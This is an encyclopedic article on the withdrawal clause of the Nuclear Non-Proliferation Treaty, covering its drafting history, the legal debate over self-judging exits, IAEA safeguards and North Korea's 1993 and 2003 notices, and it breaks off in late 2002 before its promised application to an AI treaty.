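# Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: withdrawal, the loophole, and what it means for an AI treaty

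## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its withdrawal clause

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The treaty recognises five of its members as nuclear-weapon states and sets no date by which they must disarm. All the others have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X, paragraph 1 allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. People who draft treaties to limit advanced artificial intelligence now have to decide, as the NPT's negotiators did in the 1960s, whether members may leave, on what grounds and how quickly.

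The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal. The total still includes it, as King's College London's *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) notes, and lawyers still dispute whether its exit in 2003 was valid. If it was, the treaty has 190 parties. Iran has threatened to withdraw but had not decided to when its foreign ministry's spokesman was asked on 23 November 2026, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

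### The bargain

In the mid-1960s many well-informed people expected the number of nuclear-armed states to keep rising. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. King's College London lists eleven more states that observers then thought capable of following within ten years, among them West Germany, Japan, Sweden and India. The United States worried that a nuclear-armed ally might drag it into a war it could not control, and the Soviet Union worried about nuclear-armed neighbours. In 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted guidelines for a treaty that was to be "void of any loopholes" through which states might proliferate, and to strike "an acceptable balance" between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states.

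Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I they may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them. All other parties undertake in Article II not to receive, build or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". The quoted phrase covers explosives meant for peaceful uses. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and, as the NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) explains, the technology for such a device would be indistinguishable from that of a weapon. The cut-off date also keeps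 India, Pakistan and Israel out, since they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states and would have to disarm first.

In exchange, the states that renounce weapons get a claim to nuclear technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. But the civilian and military uses of uranium require much of the same work. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The most common type of power reactor needs fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers want about 90. Most of the work of raising the percentage, called enrichment, comes at the start. By King's College London's figures, making a kilogram of 13.5 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes as much work as making a kilogram of 90 per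 cent uranium from the 13.5 per cent material. But a kilogram at 90 per cent contains as much uranium-235 as nearly seven kilograms at 13.5 per cent, so a state must first produce at least that much. By these figures, well over four-fifths of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 13.5 per cent.

A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which forms in every uranium-fuelled reactor. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel, and five to eight kilograms are enough for a simple weapon. The NPT bans neither enrichment nor reprocessing, so a member can get a long way towards a weapon without violating the treaty. The terms on which such a member may withdraw therefore matter a great deal.

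The nuclear-weapon states' side of the deal is vaguer. Article VI obliges every party, not just the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race, nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament. As King's College London points out, this commits them to negotiate, but not to agree on a measure or carry one out.

Members argue about these issues at review conferences, which they normally hold every five years and where, by custom, they decide by consensus. The conference that ended in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed outcome. According to the United Nations release, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told reporters afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remain, but that the nuclear-weapon states are wrong to assume that if they do not disarm, other members will keep honouring their own obligations.

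### How safeguards work, and when they lapse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear material since before the NPT existed, checks that states keep the promise in Article II. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the agency, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covering all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). North Korea's version, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), is a good example of how they work.

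Most of it is bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear activities into zones and keeps accounts for each one. It sends the IAEA an opening report of everything it holds, and then reports each change within thirty days of the end of the month in which the change happened. From time to time the operator measures what is physically there. The agency can then do a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock as measured

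The IAEA states the result together with its limits of accuracy. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records and make independent measurements. They also use seals and cameras, which the agreement calls "containment and surveillance", to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the information still isn't adequate, the agency can make a special inspection, which may reach places that routine inspectors do not see.

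The agreement's stated aim is "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. It provides warning but does not physically stop a government from taking the material. If the agency finds signs of possible diversion, its Board of Governors may call on the state to take urgent steps. If the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, the Board may report the matter to the UN Security Council.

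Accounts like these are only as complete as the state's declaration. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret programme in Iraq, which had appeared to be a member in good standing. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol that gives the agency more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. Signing a protocol is voluntary. By King's College London's count, 144 states now have one, while three non-nuclear-weapon members (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia) still lack even the basic safeguards agreement.

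Under Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, the agreement "shall remain in force as long as" the country "is party to the Treaty". The template for such agreements has the same rule. A state's comprehensive safeguards therefore end on the day it validly leaves the NPT, with no separate notice to the IAEA. Leaving the IAEA itself does not end them. North Korea quit the agency in 1994 and its safeguards agreement stayed in force, as the American law professor Kirgis (2003) observed in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*.

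Some safeguards may survive a state's withdrawal from the NPT. Before the treaty, the IAEA safeguarded particular shipments and plants, usually because the supplier insisted, under rules that appear in King's College London's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Those safeguards follow the supplied item and the material it produces, regardless of the owner's status under the NPT. Article 23 of North Korea's safeguards agreement suspends any such older arrangements only "while this Agreement is in force", which implies that they revive when it ends. But their coverage is limited, because they generally miss anything a state has built for itself, and the 1968 version of the rules did not cover enrichment plants.

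### What Article X provides

Paragraph 1 of Article X gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". A party may use this right if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have put its country's supreme interests in jeopardy. The party must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council, including a statement of those events. Notifying only the depositaries (the American, British and Russian governments, which keep the treaty's official documents) would not satisfy the text.

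Several other arms treaties share this supreme-interests formula. Its most important word is "decides", which makes the condition self-judging, meaning that the withdrawing state determines for itself whether it is met. No court or committee under the treaty approves a withdrawal, although lawyers disagree about how far other states may question the reasons.

NTI reports that analysts generally consider the treaty virtually impossible to amend and doubt that it would survive the attempt. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it. Governments that want to make withdrawal harder therefore have to do so without changing the text of Article X.

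Paragraph 2 required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by majority whether the NPT should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* records that the parties chose indefinite extension on 11 May 1995. This left paragraph 1 as the treaty's only provision for leaving it.

### The Security Council

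The Council receives the notice because one state's departure can damage the security of many others. The three-month notice period gives it time to assess the withdrawal and perhaps respond, according to EUNPDC's *Controversies*, part of an online course from the EU's network of non-proliferation institutes. Article X gives the Council no express power to refuse or delay an exit. But under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can find that a situation threatens the peace, and can then impose economic or diplomatic sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise military force.

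Kirgis argued that the Security Council could act even against a state that had fully complied with Article X. The Council would consider the withdrawal together with the actions that accompanied it, which in North Korea's case included expelling inspectors, restarting nuclear facilities, and planning to reprocess spent fuel and test missiles. The Council may take up such a case on its own initiative or after a referral from the IAEA's Board.

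The Security Council vote is the weak point, because a Chapter VII resolution needs the support of nine of the Council's fifteen members and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Those five are also the states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. A country with the firm support of one of them therefore has little to fear from the Council, and a nuclear-weapon state that left the treaty could veto any sanctions against itself. The Council did nothing when North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* describes this failure as a dangerous message to other states considering an exit.

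### The general law on leaving treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules that underlie Article X. The convention is younger than the NPT and does not apply retroactively, so its rules apply to the NPT mostly as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. Five of the convention's articles matter here.

- Article 54: a state may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
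- Article 56: where a treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.
- Article 60: a material breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend the treaty or, if they are unanimous, to end it.
- Article 62: an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent and the change radically transforms the duties it still has to perform.
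- Article 70: leaving ends a state's future duties under the treaty and does not touch rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty created before the exit.

An NPT member that wants to withdraw would naturally rely on Article 54 and therefore on Article X. EUNPDC presents the rules on breach and changed circumstances as part of the justification for having a withdrawal clause, but both are much harder to satisfy than a condition the departing state judges for itself. Article 56 makes omitting the clause an unreliable way to lock members in, because the omission would make withdrawal harder but leave governments to argue over what the negotiators had intended. Article 70 matters most when a state has cheated before leaving. A state that diverted material to a weapons programme while still a member remains responsible for that violation after the three-month notice period ends.

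## How the clause was drafted and what it allows

American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the supreme-interests formula in Moscow in the summer of 1963 for Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, reproduces the article's text. Article X of the NPT later repeated Article IV almost word for word, including the three months' notice to all other parties. It added only the duties to notify the UN Security Council and to state the extraordinary events in the notice.

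### The compromise in Moscow

The American and British delegations came to Moscow with a more detailed draft, dated August 1962. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, sets out the three grounds on which it would have let a party leave:

- Another party had failed to meet its obligations.
- A state outside the treaty had carried out nuclear explosions that might jeopardize the withdrawing party's national security.
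- Nobody could tell who had carried out an explosion, and it would have broken the treaty if a member was responsible, or might have jeopardized the withdrawing party's security if an outsider was.

The draft also provided for a conference of the parties, which would examine the departing state's reasons.

The Americans said they needed a withdrawal clause to get a treaty through the Senate. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, find it unclear why. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, give a reason in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). They explain that nobody expected China to join the test ban, and some senators might have insisted on being free to resume above-ground testing if China began to test, as it did in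 1964.

The Soviet Union saw no need for a withdrawal clause. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could set aside a treaty that had become contrary to its supreme interests. Writing the right down might even do harm by suggesting that it depended on the text. The two sides settled on the words "in exercising its national sovereignty". According to the American negotiator Adrian Fisher, whose account Shaker uses, each government could read this wording as support for its own theory. The Americans got an explicit right to withdraw, and the Soviets got an acknowledgement that the right came with sovereignty. Shaker agrees with the lawyers who treat the phrase as the product of a hasty compromise rather than a general rule that states may leave treaties when they like.

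Gromyko did not contest the three grounds themselves, but the one about outsiders referred too obviously to China. The Americans therefore proposed the vaguer "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it was not desirable to define such events exactly in advance, and that both sides had wanted the flexibility. The negotiators also replaced "national security" with "supreme interests". The phrase may come from the communiqué of an Anglo-American summit at Nassau in December 1962, in which Britain assigned its nuclear forces to the defence of the Western alliance except where its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

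### What the NPT's negotiators added and what they refused

The first American draft of the NPT, of 17 August 1965, already contained both additions. The American delegate presented it in Geneva to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the body that negotiated the treaty, and called the additions "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" that would not limit the basic right to withdraw. Nielsen and Simpson credit this phrase to Shaker, but he was quoting the delegate, so it is evidence of what the clause's sponsor intended. The Soviet draft of September 1965 kept the test-ban wording. By August 1967, when the two governments tabled identical drafts, the Soviet Union had accepted the American version, and nobody managed to change it afterwards.

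The superpowers also had to satisfy allies who could have built bombs themselves. Nielsen and Simpson describe West Germany and Italy as worried that NATO might dissolve and leave them unprotected. Both governments wanted to keep the option of a nuclear force under a multilateral European institution. They also disliked making an open-ended promise when the nuclear-armed states were not promising to disarm. The withdrawal clause was one of the concessions to them, along with the review conference and the initial twenty-five-year term.

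Rusk's examples of qualifying events fit these worries. Besides violations of the treaty, which American officials mentioned most often, he named the outbreak of war and the dissolution of NATO. The end of an alliance is not obviously an event "related to the subject matter" of a treaty on nuclear proliferation. The connection must be that American protection made it tolerable for West Germany and Italy to go without nuclear weapons. So the government that drafted the clause read it broadly from the beginning.

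Other countries thought the withdrawal clause too generous. Tanzania's delegate warned of abuse, and Ghana's wanted a more binding treaty without "such a loophole". Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, argued in 1966 that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power". It wanted to allow withdrawal only if a party failed to observe the treaty or if one state supplied nuclear weapons to another. Bunn and Timerbaev cite this speech as support for the American-Soviet text. The speech reads more like a request for a stricter clause, and Shaker describes Egypt as the keenest of the committee's non-aligned members to restrict the grounds for withdrawal. The final clause contains neither of Egypt's limits.

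Burma proposed making a failure to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith an explicit ground for withdrawal. Sweden's delegate thought no amendment was necessary because, if a review conference showed that the nuclear powers had blatantly disregarded the treaty's disarmament aims, members might come to regard this as an extraordinary event under the existing wording. The grievance persists. The political scientists Pretorius and Sauer describe the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one that the parties accepted as temporary, and observe that the weapons are still in place after more than fifty years.

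Nigeria wanted two further grounds for withdrawal: that the treaty's aims were "being frustrated", or that some state's refusal to join threatened the balance of power in the withdrawing party's region. Canada objected that states could interpret the first ground in many ways, and that the second might tempt governments to delay ratification until their neighbours had joined. Nigeria then proposed adding "important international developments" likely to jeopardize a country's interests, but it did so just before the committee adjourned in March 1968, and hardly anyone discussed the idea. Brazil wanted to let a state leave over circumstances that "may arise" and "may affect" its supreme interests. Poland's delegate answered that a state could then withdraw based on arbitrary hypotheses instead of verifiable facts.

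Brazil and Romania also objected to the two additions. Brazil argued that the Security Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in treaty withdrawals. It also found it strange that a departing state should have to explain itself to Council members that had never joined the treaty, probably including a permanent member. The American delegate replied that the Council may discuss any matter affecting international peace, whether or not all its members are directly involved. Romania wanted to delete the statement of events, arguing that the withdrawing government alone should decide what its notice said and that the test ban treaty required no such statement. The Soviet delegate answered that the other parties should hear the reasons from the state itself, and that a government obliged to give reasons would first have to consider how the world would react to them.

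Shaker found these answers convincing and thought the Council clearly had an interest in any withdrawal. But he didn't think the additions would stop a determined government. He concluded that a state withdrawing in bad faith would face "no boundaries" except the other parties' reactions and the Council's consideration of the state's grounds for leaving.

### The conditions, one by one

Article X contains seven conditions. Three concern the reasons for leaving and four concern the procedure.

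| Condition | Who decides whether the state has met it |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary events have occurred | The withdrawing state |
| The events relate to the treaty's subject matter | The withdrawing state |
| The events have jeopardized the country's supreme interests | The withdrawing state |
| Notice to all other parties | Anyone can check |
| Notice to the Security Council | Anyone can check |
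| A statement of the events in the notice | Anyone can check that it exists; the state chooses the events |
| Three months between notice and exit | Anyone can check, though lawyers dispute the effect of a shorter notice |

The treaty does not define "extraordinary". *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021) begins with the dictionary sense, something beyond the usual, which would exclude ordinary diplomatic friction. Some lawyers add that the event must have been unforeseeable or at least very unlikely. Evans rejects this because the negotiators accepted that another party's breach could justify leaving, and anyone who signs a treaty can foresee a breach. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012) quotes Mohammed Bedjaoui, a former president of the International Court of Justice, who proposed a different limit. He argued that North Korea could not rely on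 the state of war on its peninsula or on the American nuclear arsenal, because both had existed before it joined the treaty. This is a sensible way to read "events", but Article X gives no one the power to enforce it.

A state that complains of another party's violation could rely on the general law of breach instead of Article X. Shaker sees two advantages in using Article X. The state avoids the Vienna Convention's elaborate procedures, and its notice brings the matter before the Security Council, which puts pressure on the Council to deal with the violation. He calls the clause a "safety valve" in this sense.

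The state also decides what its "supreme interests" are, though lawyers generally assume that in a weapons treaty they are security interests. The events must already "have jeopardized" those interests, and Brazil tried and failed to include dangers that might arise later. A present threat can presumably count as an event, but a forecast that a neighbour will build a bomb in ten years looks insufficient, at least on the wording.

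The procedural conditions leave less to opinion, but the consequences of ignoring them are uncertain. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, whose analysis Joyner adopts, argued that they are duties and not preconditions, so a state that skipped one would still be out of the treaty but would, at least in theory, owe some form of reparation. Asada compared them to the duty to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council. States often neglect to report, but few would conclude that they were therefore not defending themselves. Kirgis likewise read the three-month requirement as a promise. Nielsen and Simpson are more cautious. If a state does not leave in the way the treaty prescribes, they consider the legal consequences uncertain and presumably a matter for the Council.

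If the notice period were only a promise, a state could in principle leave overnight and face the consequences later, which would defeat the period's purpose. A better solution is to treat a withdrawal with too little notice as taking effect only once the full three months have passed. Asada himself reached this result for North Korea, which claimed in January 2003 to be leaving after one day. He dated its exit to 10 April, three months after the announcement.

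### Who may judge the reasons

Most lawyers who have written on the clause think each party judges for itself whether it has grounds to withdraw, with good faith as the only check. Anthony Aust, whose textbook on treaties Nielsen and Simpson cite, held that "if it decides" gives the withdrawing party discretion, but that the duty to state the events means it must actually have grounds. Natalino Ronzitti, whom they also cite, wrote that the party makes the judgement but must do so in good faith. The idea goes back to the test ban treaty. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (Cohn 1989) quotes Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets the formula for itself but denied that its drafters could have intended "the anarchic idea" of an unfettered right to escape from treaty obligations.

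Joyner defines good faith here as sincerity and the absence of pretext. A government may leave if it really believes a threat has put its survival at risk, even if it is mistaken, but not if it has invented the threat to cover a weapons programme. There is no agreed way to tell the two cases apart, and Joyner cites the German jurist Christian Tomuschat, who found "hardly any legal remedy" against a state's own determination. So good faith mainly affects how other governments respond. Evans expects them to be more accepting of a withdrawal based on past events than of one with feeble excuses.

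Bunn and Timerbaev, by contrast, consider the right to withdraw qualified. They point out that the NPT's drafters started with a formula that gave the Security Council no role and deliberately added one, together with a duty to give reasons. In their view this "clearly suggests" that the Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are adequate. If the Council found that a withdrawal might threaten the peace, it could delay or prevent it, or attach conditions. They also criticise the United States for telling the 2005 review conference that withdrawal was a "sovereign right", which they consider inconsistent with its position in the negotiations. The American government did not return to the position they ascribe to it, and stated in a 2007 working paper, which both Evans and Joyner quote, that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect" if other countries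 find the reasons frivolous or improper.

Both camps accept that governments may criticise an exit and that the Council may respond to a threat to the peace. They disagree about whether anyone can keep a state in the treaty against its will. Joyner argues that others may question the state's determinations but may not veto or overrule them. His reading fits the text of Article X better. The words "if it decides" come before all three substantive conditions, and the statement need only describe events that the state itself "regards" as having jeopardized its interests. The American delegate's assurance in 1965 that the additions left the basic right intact also counts against Bunn and Timerbaev.

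Their argument is stronger if it rests on the UN Charter, which gives the Council powers that do not depend on Article X, though the limits of those powers are uncertain. Evans considers the objection that the Council exceeds its powers if it tells a state to rejoin a treaty it has lawfully left, as it told North Korea to do in 2009. He finds the argument that the Council acted within its powers persuasive in that case, because North Korea had a secret weapons programme.

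Joyner developed his reading to determine whether Iran could leave the NPT. In 2012, Iranian officials were complaining that Western governments denied their country the peaceful nuclear benefits the treaty had promised, that sanctions against it were unlawful, that the United States and Israel had sabotaged its facilities and killed its scientists, and that the IAEA served Western aims. Joyner did not need to decide whether these complaints were all true. He concluded that Iran could withdraw on its own determination, and that neither other states nor the Security Council would have a basis to declare the withdrawal ineffective.

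He added that Iran's reasons were at least as compelling as those the United States gave for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, to which Russia raised no legal objection. This comparison is the weaker part of his case. That treaty's withdrawal clause, as Bunn and Timerbaev note, did not involve the Security Council, and Russia's failure to object to one withdrawal does not bind the members of the NPT. The question now has practical importance because on 28 March 2026 an Iranian member of parliament introduced a bill to withdraw from the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.

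### Testing "related to the subject matter"

Of the three substantive conditions, the link to the treaty's subject matter is the most useful to critics, because they can compare a state's reasons with the text. This condition was fairly narrow in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, whose subject was above-ground testing. It is much broader in the NPT, which deals with weapons, safeguards, civilian nuclear energy and disarmament. Evans suggests that it could cover security threats in general, because the treaty's subject is bound up with the aim of reducing conflict between states. It is hard to think of a grave threat that this reading would exclude, so the condition would restrict almost nothing. Bunn and Timerbaev read it more narrowly and dismissed North Korea's complaint about American and South Korean military exercises, arguing that the exercises neither involved nuclear weapons nor related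 to non-proliferation.

Suppose first that a neighbour tests a nuclear weapon. This satisfies either reading. It closely resembles the 1962 draft's ground for withdrawal over explosions by states outside the treaty, and it is also a violation if the neighbour belongs to the NPT. Any doubt would be about the other conditions, such as whether the event is extraordinary. A first test plainly is, but a tenth is less so, especially if the complaining state joined the treaty knowing that its neighbour had the bomb.

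Economic sanctions are a harder case. They can do enough damage for a government to claim that its supreme interests are in danger. Evans accepts this about the sanctions that the United States reimposed on Iran after leaving the 2015 nuclear deal, but he finds it "perhaps questionable" whether they relate to the NPT's subject matter. Much depends on why sanctions are imposed. Those over human rights or a border dispute have no visible connection with the treaty, but those meant to stop a member from enriching uranium do, because the member will say they deny it the peaceful nuclear activity that Article IV protects. If other states imposed them because the member had broken its safeguards agreement, however, it would be citing the consequences of its own breach as a reason to leave, which would be hard to reconcile with good faith.

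In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked inspected nuclear facilities in Iran. JURIST's *The Non-Proliferation Regime in Peril* (2025) names Fordo, Esfahan and Natanz as the American targets and treats Iran's withdrawal from the treaty as one possible repercussion. Modern Diplomacy's opinion piece *Iran’s Breaking Point* (2025) argued that, from Iran's perspective, the strikes had met Article X's threshold for withdrawal.

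The clause's wording strongly supports that argument, because an armed attack is extraordinary and directly endangers security. A possible objection is that bombing an enrichment plant does not spread nuclear weapons and so has nothing to do with proliferation. But the plants were under the inspections that the NPT requires, and a member whose declared sites are bombed can argue that it has not received what it was promised under the treaty. The negotiating record also supports the argument, since Rusk had named war as an example and Australia had defended withdrawal as a last resort for non-nuclear countries facing aggression. Good faith could still be an issue if the state had already been preparing to leave and was using the attack as a pretext.

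### The member that leaves without provocation

In all three of these cases, somebody else acts first. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators also discussed violations by other members or acts by states outside the treaty, and that they seem to have given little thought to a member that withdrew when neither had happened. Such a state might join, acquire reactors and enrichment plants under inspection, train its engineers, and leave once it was ready to build a weapon.

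The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes declassified documents in which American officials warned, near the end of the negotiations, that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. Negotiators nevertheless left the clause as it had stood since 1967. It requires the same three months' notice and the same statement whether a government is alarmed by a neighbour's bomb or has spent ten years preparing its own.

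## North Korea's two notices of withdrawal, 1993 and 2003

North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT twice. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Ford, a former American official, notes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that the first announcement came after the country was caught doing undeclared plutonium work, and the second after American officials confronted it with evidence of a secret effort to enrich uranium.

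### Joining the treaty and the first inspections

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985 because it wanted Soviet reactors. The Soviet Union had already supplied a research reactor and apparently made membership a condition for two more, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT*. KCNA (2003), North Korea's state news agency, confirmed the condition in a report justifying the withdrawal, but said the Soviet Union had promised three reactors and complained that the project never got beyond a land survey.

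By then North Korea could manage without Soviet help. At the Yongbyon nuclear complex its engineers had built a small reactor that runs on natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons. KCNA said the design was chosen because the country has its own deposits of uranium and graphite. The design also suits a weapons programme, because it needs no enriched fuel and produces plutonium. The engineers were also working on two larger reactors and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was in effect a reprocessing plant.

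The NPT gives a new member eighteen months to conclude its safeguards agreement, but North Korea took more than six years. KCNA, the state news agency, blamed the delay on the American nuclear weapons in South Korea and on Team Spirit, a large joint American and South Korean military exercise. In September 1991 the United States announced that it would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and in January 1992 the two allies called off the exercise. North Korea signed the safeguards agreement later that month. Its parliament approved it "on the premise" that no NPT member would station nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula or threaten the country with them. The agreement depends only on North Korea's membership of the NPT, but the government was already treating its obligations as conditional on American behaviour.

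North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992, and inspectors visited six times between late May and the following February. The visits went fairly smoothly until the inspectors' findings differed from the report. Reprocessing leaves radioactive waste, which can show how much plutonium a plant has separated and when, so the agency asked to take samples at two sites where it suspected North Korea kept such waste. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection.

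KCNA defended the refusal by saying that the sites were military bases with no connection to the nuclear programme, that the demand relied on American intelligence, and that IAEA officials had passed inspection results to Washington. North Korea had some reason to worry about spying, since it had only an armistice with the United States. But if a government could block a special inspection by calling a site military, it could hide anything there.

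### The notice of 12 March 1993

Team Spirit resumed in March 1993, and North Korea declared a state of "semi-war". A few days later it gave notice of withdrawal. It cited the exercise, which it regarded as preparation for a nuclear attack, and the IAEA's demand to inspect the two sites, which it attributed to the agency's bias.

The complaint about the IAEA fits Article X's subject-matter condition better than the complaint about the exercise, because safeguards are part of the NPT. But the event that supposedly jeopardized North Korea's supreme interests was an attempt to enforce an agreement it had signed a year earlier. If that justifies withdrawal, a member can withdraw whenever inspectors become suspicious.

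Time's *inspection lockout* reported that the withdrawal removed the legal basis for the special inspection. But the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the three months' notice ran out on 12 June, so the legal basis would have ended only then. This made little practical difference, because the IAEA had no means of forcing its way in.

The three depositary governments replied on 1 April with a joint statement questioning whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the subject matter of the treaty, as Article X requires. According to a United Nations record, they sent the statement the next day to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. They could only express doubt, because the treaty does not allow depositaries to reject a notice.

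On 8 April the members of the Security Council welcomed efforts to resolve the situation in a statement and encouraged the IAEA to keep consulting North Korea. On 11 May the UN Security Council (1993) adopted Resolution 825, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its announcement and comply with its safeguards agreement, but did not invoke Chapter VII or threaten sanctions. In the preamble the Council referred to North Korea's "intention" to withdraw, so it evidently regarded the country as still a party to the treaty.

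### The suspension and the Agreed Framework

North Korea used the notice period to obtain direct talks with the United States. On 11 June 1993, with one day left, the two governments issued a joint statement. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, against North Korea and to respect its sovereignty. North Korea "unilaterally" decided to suspend its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The three-month notice period had given other governments time to talk a member out of leaving, as the drafters of Article X had hoped. But North Korea did not take back its notice, and the joint statement did not require it to.

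North Korea then claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. According to KCNA, the safeguards agreement was in "virtual suspension" from 12 June 1993, and the country owed inspectors only what they needed to maintain the "continuity of safeguards". In 1993 it let them only replace the tapes and batteries in their monitoring equipment, and it kept the two suspected waste sites closed. KCNA quoted an American diplomat, Thomas Hubbard, and the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, to show that they had acknowledged the unique status. Both men seem to have been describing an awkward situation rather than granting an exemption.

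Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the claim "legally untenable" in a February 2003 speech to the IAEA's Board (reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, 2003). The Board and the IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, had both declared the safeguards agreement binding and in force. North Korea's position was also inconsistent, because if it had suspended its withdrawal, it was still a party to the NPT and the agreement applied in full.

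The dispute became dangerous in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from the Yongbyon reactor without inspectors present. The IAEA had repeatedly asked to be there, because inspecting the fuel could help it reconstruct the programme's history and make sure North Korea diverted none of the plutonium. The United States seriously considered military action. Former president Jimmy Carter helped defuse the crisis in June, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea concluded the Agreed Framework.

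Under this agreement North Korea undertook to:

- freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant, with the IAEA verifying the freeze
- remain a party to the NPT
- comply fully with its safeguards agreement, but only after it had received a significant part of the new reactors described below.

The United States undertook to:

- organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003
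- supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first of them was finished
- move towards normal political and economic relations
- give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The freeze stopped North Korea from producing plutonium until the end of 2002, as IAEA inspectors at Yongbyon confirmed. In return, the United States accepted a long delay in resolving the discrepancies that had started the crisis. The IAEA never managed to verify North Korea's initial report of 1992.

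### How the agreement collapsed

Each side complained that the other had not kept the bargain. According to KCNA, the contract to supply the reactors came almost eight months late, work on the site began only in August 1997, and by January 2003 the consortium had done little more than prepare the ground. KCNA also complained that oil arrived irregularly, that the United States did not significantly ease its sanctions until September 1999, and that Washington never gave the formal assurances it had promised. The International Peace Institute gives the consortium more credit for the infrastructure it built, but agrees that American support for the agreement had weakened by the time the Bush administration took office in 2001. In January 2002 President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil". Two months later the American press reported that North Korea was on a list of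 possible targets for nuclear attack.

American officials believed that North Korea had meanwhile opened a second route to a bomb. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, visited Pyongyang in early October 2002 and confronted his hosts with evidence of a uranium enrichment programme. On 16 October the United States announced that they had admitted to it, which North Korea repeatedly denied. Kerr, in *North Korea Chronology*, gives the dates of what followed:

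- 14 November 2002: the reactor consortium suspends oil deliveries.
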